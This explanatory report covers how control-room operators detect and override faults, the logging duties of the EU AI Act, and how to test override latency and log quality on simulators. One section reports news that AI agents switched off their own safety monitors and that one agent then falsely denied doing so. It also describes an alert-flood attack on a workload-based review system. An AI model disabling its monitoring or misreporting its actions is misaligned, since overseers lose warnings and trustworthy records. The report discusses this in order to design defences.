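Abbas and colleagues suggest that participants found it hard to follow the AI system's recommendations precisely while many alarms were coming in. The type of fault may also have mattered, because a quick diagnosis is most valuable when it leads to a quick repair, and in scenario 3 participants could only keep adjusting the temperature until time ran out.

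### Predicting correct responses from behavior

Plants already log alarms and operator actions, so a program that could recognize a struggling operator from those logs would need no cameras or body sensors. Amazu and colleagues tested whether a Bayesian network and a logistic regression could tell successful runs from failed ones. The Bayesian network classified 89.5 percent of runs correctly and the logistic regression 86 percent.

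In an average test of the Bayesian network, 23 of 82 runs had failed. The network identified about 18 of the 23 and wrongly flagged three or four of the 59 successful runs. This is a good result, but the 89.5 percent looks more impressive than it is:

- Predicting success every time would be right in 59 of 82 runs, or 72 percent.
- Predicting failure in scenario 3 and success in the other two would be right about 82 percent of the time, judging by the success rates that the network itself estimated.

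The data on behavior and alarms improved on a simple rule based on the scenario by about seven percentage points. In a real control room, nobody would know in advance which scenario had begun.

The number of alarms was the best single predictor of failure in the Bayesian network, followed by the scenario. Reaction time did not help predict the outcome in either model. In the Bayesian network, the researchers found no reaction-time cutoff that helped separate success from failure. A plant that times only the first control action could therefore be measuring something that has little to do with whether the operator solves the problem.

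Many of the predictors were also available too late to help. The models used the total number of alarms and the response time for the whole run, and failure itself produces more alarms. Abbas and colleagues say that reaction, response and recovery times can be calculated only after a run has ended. The models are therefore better at classifying finished runs than at warning a supervisor. A fair test of early warning would use only the first few minutes of data and report how long before the failure the warning came.

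Adding participants' questionnaire ratings of their own workload and awareness to the logistic regression did not improve its predictions. Its accuracy with the ratings was 84 percent. Participants gave these ratings after each run, so someone who had just lost control of the reactor may have reported low awareness for that reason.

### Estimating a reviewer's workload from other data

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) considers a submarine technician who watches a security display for a network of almost a thousand devices. An AI system investigates unusual events and writes step-by-step explanations of its conclusions for the technician to review, but the explanations arrive faster than anyone can read them.

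A common approach is to send human reviewers only the cases that look riskiest or in which the AI system is least confident. Conklin and colleagues object that this assumes a reviewer always has the same capacity. They propose estimating a submarine technician's workload from data the submarine already records.

| Data | High workload | Low workload |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Periscope depth or traveling on the surface | Deep |
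| Nearby vessels and other contacts | More than 15 | Fewer than 5 |
| Maneuvers in the past hour | Three or more | No rule |
| Emergency or self-defense | Torpedo in the water, for example | No rule |
| Training displays | No rule | In use |

When workload is high, the system would handle more minor alerts automatically. It would send more alerts to the technician when a separate estimate shows that the submarine is highly exposed to attack through its outside connections. For each explanation, the system would choose one of four actions: handle it automatically and log it, ask the technician to check the riskiest step, ask for a full review, or send it to specialists on shore if communications allow.

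All of this is a proposal. Conklin and colleagues did not time any reviewers or test whether the submarine's data predict how many problems a technician misses. They call that central claim a hypothesis and say the rules need calibration against recorded data. Their alert numbers come from other work, such as a security company's finding that security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day. That is about 31 every ten minutes, close to the rate at which refinery operators and pipeline controllers fell behind in the Louisiana State University experiment, although a team can share the work.

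Amazu and colleagues describe an earlier study at a nuclear research simulator, in which programs estimated operators' workload from speech, alarms and use of the controls. Using data from the control system, the programs were right 61 percent of the time for crews and about 72 percent for individual operators. This suggests that such data are useful, but that a system would often misjudge how busy someone was.

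The design is vulnerable to attack. Conklin and colleagues exclude some signals because an attacker could influence them, but they include alert volume when they estimate the technician's capacity. An attacker who triggered a burst of harmless alerts could make the technician seem overloaded, and the system might then hide the alert that mattered. The separate exposure estimate would reduce this risk only if it detected the danger.

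The authors also see a risk that technicians would learn to approve whatever the AI system recommends, so they would keep every automatically handled explanation for later audit and regularly send the technician a sample to review. Those samples could also provide the evidence the proposal now lacks. They would support it if reviewers missed more problems in busy periods than in quiet ones and the submarine's data predicted when.

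### When the operator has to override an AI agent

An AI agent can take a long series of actions without asking a person about each one. An override then consists of a command to stop the agent and whatever is needed to undo or contain its actions.

An agent can act many times before the command takes effect:

actions before the stop = actions per second × seconds until the stop takes effect

An agent that acts every two seconds would take 13 more actions while a supervisor spent 26 seconds on an alarm, and 1,800 in an hour without a warning. Some actions cannot be reversed. A person can prevent the harm from a single message to an outside organization only by checking the message before the agent sends it.

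In October 2026 The Business Times reported that one of Anthropic's AI models had submitted a false tip to a police website during the company's testing and internal use. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it. If stopping the agent took one minute, cutting that to one second would shorten the total time by about 0.001 percent, while faster detection could shorten it by weeks.

How much of the two months counts as override latency depends on when the first cue reached someone. If an alert arrived and nobody read it, override latency began when it arrived, as with the leak alarm at Marshall, and the remedy is more attention to alerts. If the only evidence was an entry in a log that nobody was monitoring, the wait was cue delay, and the remedy is to add an alert.

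An agent's actions can also remove the cue. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an agent switched off security alerts on October 3 while repairing a testing system. It had instructions not to send messages on the company's chat application. Three days later, another agent removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then told a programmer that it had not done so. OpenAI also found several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off.

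OpenAI could not tell whether the agents had acted this way because they followed their instructions too eagerly or because they tended to avoid monitoring. The difference matters for training future agents, but the supervisor loses the warning in both cases. FirstEnergy's operators faced a similar problem in 2003, when their alarm software froze and the lack of alarms seemed to mean that nothing was wrong.

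A regular test message would have exposed the failure at FirstEnergy. It can also reveal that an agent has switched off its monitor, but only if the message comes from a computer that the agent cannot change. The check should also confirm that a test violation produces an alert, because an agent can weaken the monitor's rules and leave it running.

The agent falsely denied the action that investigators most needed to know about, which shows why an agent's own account cannot serve as the record of what it did. One case does not show how often agents give false accounts, but because an account can be false on this point, every account needs an outside check.

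Research cited by Conklin and colleagues shows that the explanations AI systems write as they work often do not reflect how the system reached its answer. These explanations are still worth keeping, as operators' notes are, but evidence of what happened should come from the systems that received the commands. Those systems can record the command, the time and the agent's identity without relying on the agent.

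Each agent needs its own login. If an agent uses its supervisor's account, the log will record both the agent's commands and the supervisor's command to stop them under the supervisor's name.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI used as a safety component in running road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, so the law covers some systems that control rooms may use.

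Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that human overseers can, as appropriate, disregard or reverse its output and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. This concern is reasonable, given how closely participants in the formaldehyde study watched the suggestion box.

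If an AI system controls a reactor's cooling, ending the program could leave a valve in the wrong position. The plant is in a "safe state" only when an operator or an ordinary automatic control has taken over and the plant is stable, so the stop time has to be measured to that point.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations and monitor how the system is working. Under Articles 19 and 26, companies that provide or use the system must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months.

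For control rooms, the Act leaves the main quantities open:

- It sets no maximum time for a stop and does not define when the clock starts.
- It does not say how accurate time stamps must be, while the North American grid standard limits clock error to 2 milliseconds.
- It sets no minimum share of events that must reach the log when the system is busy.

The Act lists what logs must contain at a minimum for one kind of high-risk system, remote biometric identification, which recognizes people at a distance. Those logs must record when each use started and ended and who verified the results. The Act has no similar list for AI in a power grid's control room.

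A general rule has the advantage of not imposing one stopping time on every system. A stopping time that is safe for a traffic system may be useless in a chemical plant, so a single limit would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. But the law could have required each provider to measure and publish a stop time for a stated workload, without setting the time itself. Without such a requirement, a system could have a stop button and an automatic log and still respond too slowly or lose entries when many events arrive at once.

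These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, including critical infrastructure, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. An electricity company that installs such a system in 2026 therefore has to set its own limits for stopping time and log quality.

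## How to test both in one exercise

A company that sets its own limits for override latency and log quality also needs a way to test whether it meets them. The nuclear industry tests finished control rooms through integrated system validation, in which operators handle simulated events on a full-scale simulator. Testers check whether the equipment, software, procedures and people together keep the plant safe. The NRC describes the method in NUREG-0711 (2012), the guide its staff use to review control room designs. Its *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) explains how staff can tailor these reviews to new kinds of reactor, some of which may have few operators or no traditional control room.

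The same runs can test the log, because every command the crew gives should appear in it. The simulator has to feed a copy of the plant's own logging system, with the same software, buffers and clocks, because otherwise the exercise tests only the simulator's recorder.

The example below uses 20 crews and made-up results. Each crew does eight runs of 30 minutes, four with a fault that requires an override and four without. That takes four hours per crew, or 80 hours of simulator time, plus setup and briefings.

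### Choosing the faults and load levels

NUREG-0711 warns against choosing mainly scenarios that are familiar, easy to run or sure to end well. It asks for failed alarms and displays, high workload, sudden changes in workload, and situations in which operators take over from an automatic system. Four conditions cover much of this:

| Condition | Alarms in ten minutes | Displays |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2 | All working |
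| Busy | 10 | All working |
| Flood | 30 | All working |
| Failed display | 10 | Main trend display frozen |

These rates run from one that EEMUA considers manageable to one at which experienced operators fell behind in the Louisiana State University experiment. The failed-display condition has the same alarm rate as the busy one, so any difference between them comes from lost data, not extra alarms. The display should freeze instead of going blank, because a frozen reading can look normal, as FirstEnergy's strip charts did in 2003.

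In an alarm flood, the first alarm from the fault should always arrive at the same point, for example five minutes in, because the queue of earlier alarms grows with time.

Using one fault in all four conditions would isolate the effect of load, but crews would recognize it the second time. The exercise therefore needs four faults of similar difficulty, here with ten minutes available for each. Every crew meets each fault once and each condition once:

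| Fault run | Crews 1–5 | Crews 6–10 | Crews 11–15 | Crews 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, routine | B, busy | C, flood | D, failed display |
| Second | B, flood | A, failed display | D, routine | C, busy |
| Third | C, failed display | D, flood | A, busy | B, routine |
| Fourth | D, busy | C, routine | B, failed display | A, flood |

Across all 20 crews, each fault occurs five times in each condition. NUREG/CR-6393 (1997), a more detailed NRC guide, varies the order of scenarios with a simpler rotation of this kind, called a Latin square. It also explains how carelessly assigning scenarios to crews can let a bad design pass. If a weak crew gets all the easy scenarios and a strong crew gets all the hard ones, both may succeed, although the weak crew would have failed the hard ones. Assigning scenarios at random prevents this only when there are many crews.

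One of the four faults should be an automatic function doing the wrong thing. If the control room has an AI adviser, this could be a wrong recommendation, which the formaldehyde experiments did not test.

### Runs that need no override

A crew could achieve short latencies by shutting the plant down at the first alarm, so the exercise also counts false overrides. In each condition, it includes one run in which the right response is to leave the system alone. These runs should still look as if they might need an override. For example, a failed sensor might report high pressure while a second gauge shows a normal value, or an automatic control might make a large but correct adjustment.

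Even a low rate of false overrides can be costly. If a plant has 100 such situations a year and crews override needlessly in 5 percent of them, it will have five false overrides a year. If each one shuts the plant down, that may be a bigger problem than a response that is 30 seconds slower.

The extra runs also make crews less certain that a fault is coming. This reduces, but does not remove, the alertness that led eight Oak Ridge teams to act before the alarm.

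### Keeping the faults unannounced

The first cue arrives between the 5th and 15th minute of a run, so testers can watch every crew for at least 15 minutes afterwards. Runs without a fault are the same length. NUREG/CR-6393 recommends that, where possible, neither the operators nor the staff who deal with them know what will happen. A tester who knows that a pump is about to fail may glance at it or answer a question too helpfully. The person running the simulator has to know, so they should sit in another room. Staff who play field workers or managers by telephone should follow a script.

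Participants should be licensed operators, not instructors or members of the design team, and crews should not be chosen for their skill. They train on the control room until their performance stops improving, but do not practice the test faults. A pilot run with a crew outside the test can reveal an alarm that never sounds or a camera that does not cover a workstation.

Testing 20 crews may take weeks, and operators talk to each other. If later crews are clearly faster than earlier ones, they may have heard about the faults. Replacing a fault halfway through would unbalance the rotation, so it is better to prepare two or three variants of each fault in advance.

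An override in a simulator also has no real consequences for the plant. In a 1985 incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, an operator did not start an emergency cooling method that the procedures called for. Starting it would have released radioactive water into the containment building and meant a long shutdown for cleaning. A simulator crew has no such reason to hesitate, so its latencies for expensive overrides are probably too short. Scripted calls from a manager about lost production may recreate some of the pressure. The NRC lists the absence of conflicts between production and safety as a limitation that a validation report may need to state.

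### The reference record

Because the log cannot reveal its own missing entries, testers need a separate record of what happened, made from several sources:

- The simulator's own state shows when each switch, valve and reading changed.
- Video and sound show who gave each command and what the crew said.
- Observers note things that are hard to see on a recording, such as a procedure open at the wrong page.

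Mortenson and Boring describe a partial example in *Performance Shaping Factors as Operator Performance Measures for Validation*. A crew from the Robinson nuclear plant ran a turbine startup, a steam generator leak and other events on a simulator at Idaho National Laboratory. Two evaluators recorded and timestamped operator actions and plant changes, while a third used a handheld camera. On the second day, the crew talked through the same events using unresponsive mockups of the new displays. Such a walkthrough can improve a design but cannot measure override latency.

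Observers are the least precise of the three sources. At Oak Ridge, observers could not reliably follow four people at once, and someone writing down a time can easily be off by a second or two. Fixed cameras are better for identifying who did what. At 25 frames a second, they can place a visible action to within 0.04 seconds if their clock is right.

All the recorders should take their time from one trusted clock. To check them, the testers can light a lamp in view of every camera and have the simulator record the same signal at the start and end of each session. The second check reveals any drift like that at Three Mile Island.

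People who list actions from the video should not see the plant's log until they have finished. Otherwise they may use it to settle unclear moments and copy its errors into the reference list. A second person should independently list the actions in some of the same recordings. If the two lists attribute 3 percent of the actions differently, the exercise cannot show that the log attributes 99 percent of them correctly.

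### Scoring each run

Before the first run, the testers write down the first cue for each fault, every override they would accept as correct, and the reading that shows its effect. With ten minutes available, they score the fault runs like this:

| What happens | Score |
|---|---|
| A correct override takes effect within 10 minutes | On time |
| A correct override takes effect after 10 minutes | Late |
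| A wrong override comes first, then a correct one | Latency runs to the correct one, and the wrong one also counts as an error |
| A wrong override makes a correct one impossible | Never acted correctly |
| The run ends without a correct override | Never acted correctly |

If a crew acts before the listed cue, the testers check the video and the displays for an earlier sign of the fault. If they find one, they move the cue for every crew that could have seen it. If they don't, the action was a guess and should not improve the crew's latency.

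The testers then check each operator action in the reference record against the log. The log is fully correct for an action if it includes that action with the right content, time and author. When the operator has ten minutes to override, an error of up to one second in the logged time is acceptable.

Suppose a crew takes 40 actions. The log misses two, gives two the wrong time and attributes three to the wrong person, and one entry has both of the last two errors. That makes six actions with at least one error:

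fully correct actions = (40 − 6) ÷ 40 = 85 percent

The separate counts show what to repair. A faster logger may fix missing entries, and separate logins may fix entries that name the wrong person. Testers should also count entries for actions that nobody took, because a search for missing actions would not find them. The exercise produces too few events to find the log's capacity, so the plant still needs the injected-event test.

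### Crews that never act

Suppose that 18 of the 20 crews made a correct override during the flood, after these times in minutes:

3.1, 3.6, 4.0, 4.3, 4.7, 5.0, 5.4, 5.8, 6.1, 6.4, 6.8, 7.1, 7.5, 7.9, 8.4, 8.8, 9.3, 9.8

The other two had not acted 15 minutes after the cue, so their latencies are censored observations. A spreadsheet that leaves their cells blank will drop them from the calculation, with these results:

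| Measure | All 20 crews | Two crews dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Late or never | 2 of 20 (10%) | 0 of 18 |
| Median | 6.6 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| 90th percentile | 9.8 minutes | 9.3 minutes |
| 95th percentile | More than 15 minutes | 9.8 minutes |
| Mean | At least 7.2 minutes | 6.3 minutes |

The 90th percentile is the time within which 90 percent of crews acted, which is the time of the 18th fastest crew out of 20. Dropping the two crews that did not act hardly changes the median, but it removes every failure and brings the 95th percentile below the ten-minute limit. The mean is a poor summary here because calculating it requires knowing how long those two crews would have taken. The median does not depend on those times as long as more than half of the crews acted.

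A run may also end early for a reason unrelated to the crew, such as a simulator crash. Suppose five crews face a fault. Three act after 3, 5 and 8 minutes, one never acts, and the simulator crashes six minutes into the other crew's response. Counting the interrupted crew as a failure would be unfair, but dropping it would waste the knowledge that it had not acted in six minutes. The Kaplan-Meier method keeps that crew in the calculation until the crash. After each override, it multiplies the share still waiting by the fraction of the remaining crews that have not acted:

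1. After 3 minutes, 4 of 5 crews are still waiting, or 80 percent.
2. After 5 minutes, 3 of those 4 are still waiting, and 80% × 3/4 = 60 percent.
3. After 6 minutes the interrupted crew leaves the calculation, so two remain.
4. After 8 minutes, 1 of those 2 is still waiting, and 60% × 1/2 = 30 percent.

Dropping the interrupted crew would give 25 percent, and counting it as a failure would give 40 percent. The method is valid only if the interruption was unrelated to the crew's performance. If an instructor stops a run because the crew is lost, the run counts as a failure.

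### What 20 crews can show

If p is the true share of crews that would be late or never act, one crew has a 1 − p chance of being on time. For n independent crews:

chance that nobody is late = (1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest late rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result, we set this chance to 5 percent. For 20 crews:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9 percent

If all 20 of 20 crews override in time, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the late rate is still 13.9 percent. Lowering that limit to 5 percent takes 59 crews with no late override, or 93 crews if one is late.

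A large test with no failures allowed is also hard for a good control room to pass:

| True late rate | Chance that none of 20 crews is late | Chance that none of 59 crews is late |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 30% |
| 5% | 36% | 5% |
| 10% | 12% | 0.2% |

A control room whose true rate of late overrides is 2 percent would fail the 59-crew test seven times in ten. A plant that can test many crews should therefore decide in advance how many late overrides it will accept.

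The same arithmetic limits the percentiles. The chance that all 20 crews are faster than the true 90th percentile is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent, so even the slowest crew's time may understate it. Estimates of the 95th percentile are even less certain, and 20 crews are too few for a useful estimate of the 99th. For responses this slow, any figure from a fitted time-reliability curve would depend mostly on the curve's assumed shape.

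### When a plant has too few crews

Few plants have 20 crews, let alone 59. With five crews and no late override, the limit is 45 percent. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017) reports on a workshop of invited specialists who faced this problem. Trained crews and simulator time are scarce, so it is hard to run enough trials for valid statistics. The organizers asked whether statistical inference was meaningful for control room validation at all.

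One reply is to use each crew several times. If 20 crews each do three fault runs in the same condition, the plant has 60 results, apparently enough for a limit of 5 percent. But a crew that is slow once may be slow again, so its second run adds less information than a new crew would. A rough correction is:

effective number of runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (runs per crew − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between runs by the same crew. It is 0 if one result says nothing about the next and 1 if the crew always gets the same result. With no late override in 60 runs, the limits are:

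| r | Effective number of runs | Upper limit on late rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 37.5 | 7.7% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% |

In the Oak Ridge results, a team's rank in one exercise was only weakly related to its rank in the next, which suggests that r may be low when the faults differ. Extra runs should use new faults, because crews may remember the answer to a repeated fault, and r does not correct for that.

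Plants with the same control room can also pool their results. If three plants each tested 20 crews and had no late overrides, the limit would be 4.9 percent for the three together but 13.9 percent for each plant alone. A pooled report should also show each plant separately, because differences between plants can be large. At Oak Ridge, the three utilities' rates of missed control movements ranged from zero to 10.4 percent. If three of 60 crews were late and all three worked at one plant, the pooled rate would be 5 percent and that plant's rate would be 15 percent.

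Tests at earlier stages of a design could supply more data. In *Formative Evaluation for Optimal Upgrades in Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms*, Boring recommends testing when a design is about 30, 70 and 100 percent complete. This finds problems while they are cheap to fix, but the early response times are for a design that later changed. How to combine results across stages was a main topic of the comments that shaped the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Multi-Stage Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019). For latency, the safest choice is to count only runs on the final design.

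A third reply is to set the pass criteria in advance. Participants in the 2015 workshop recommended objective, cautious safety criteria that someone independent has set and confirmed. The time available qualifies if engineers have calculated it from the plant's behavior. For the log, a plant can compare the result with its existing system or set a requirement based on what its investigators need. Setting criteria in advance stops a plant from moving the limit after a bad result, but it does not increase the information the plant gets from testing 20 crews.

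With a small sample, NUREG/CR-6393 suggests comparing the spread of the results with the criterion to see whether the margin is large enough. If crews have ten minutes, five crews that take two to three minutes are much better evidence than five that take seven to nine, although a count of late crews would be zero in both cases.

Boring attributes a different objection to Fuld (2007), that one set of tests may not generalize to every later situation. Testing more crews would not answer this objection, because fifty-nine crews facing four faults give no direct evidence about a fifth. NUREG/CR-6393 accepts that a test can show only that a design has survived a serious challenge, not that it will always work. When simulator time is short, a plant may therefore learn more from testing a new, difficult fault than from repeating an old one.

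### Reading the results

The made-up results for the 20 crews might look like this:

| Measure | Routine | Busy | Flood | Failed display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median latency (minutes) | 3.2 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| 90th percentile (minutes) | 5.1 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 12.4 |
| Late or never | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Upper limit on late rate | 13.9% | 13.9% | 28.3% | 34.4% |
| False overrides | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
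| Actions fully correct in the log | 99% | 99% | 86% | 98% |
| Overrides that the log alone can time | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 14 of 18 | 19 of 19 |
| Median latency from the log alone (minutes) | 3.2 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 6.0 |

Suppose the plant had required no late overrides and at least 95 percent of actions logged fully correctly. The routine and busy conditions would pass, the failed-display condition would fail on latency, and the flood condition would fail on both. A single average would hide these differences, since only 5 of the 80 fault runs (6 percent) had overrides that were late or never succeeded.

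The median understates the harm done by the failed display, because the typical crew still had almost four minutes to spare but the 90th percentile was over the limit. Because the alarm rate was the same as in the busy condition, the plant should first look for a way to make a frozen display obvious, for example by showing the age of each reading.

The two failures in the flood are weak evidence that alarm load makes crews miss the limit. If load made no difference, two failures split at random between the busy and flood conditions would both fall in the flood one time in four. The latencies are better evidence because each crew worked in both conditions. If 17 of the 20 crews were slower in the flood, chance alone would produce 17 or more only about once in 800 tests. The rotation keeps differences between the faults from causing this pattern.

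The next step is to check which crews failed and on which fault. If both crews that never acted in the flood had fault C, the procedure for fault C may be unclear. If those crews also acted late when the display failed, they may need more training. The four false overrides in the flood suggest that some crews acted before they understood the problem, so telling everyone to respond faster could make this worse.

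The last two rows show how relying on the log changes the measured latency. In the flood, the log lost the cue or the effect for four of the slower overrides (7.9, 8.8, 9.3 and 9.8 minutes), and it had no override to time for the two crews that never acted. An investigator with only the log would find 14 overrides, with a median of 5.6 minutes and a maximum of 8.4. After a real flood, the plant would have no reference record to correct these figures, so it should repair the log before using it to judge how quickly its operators respond.
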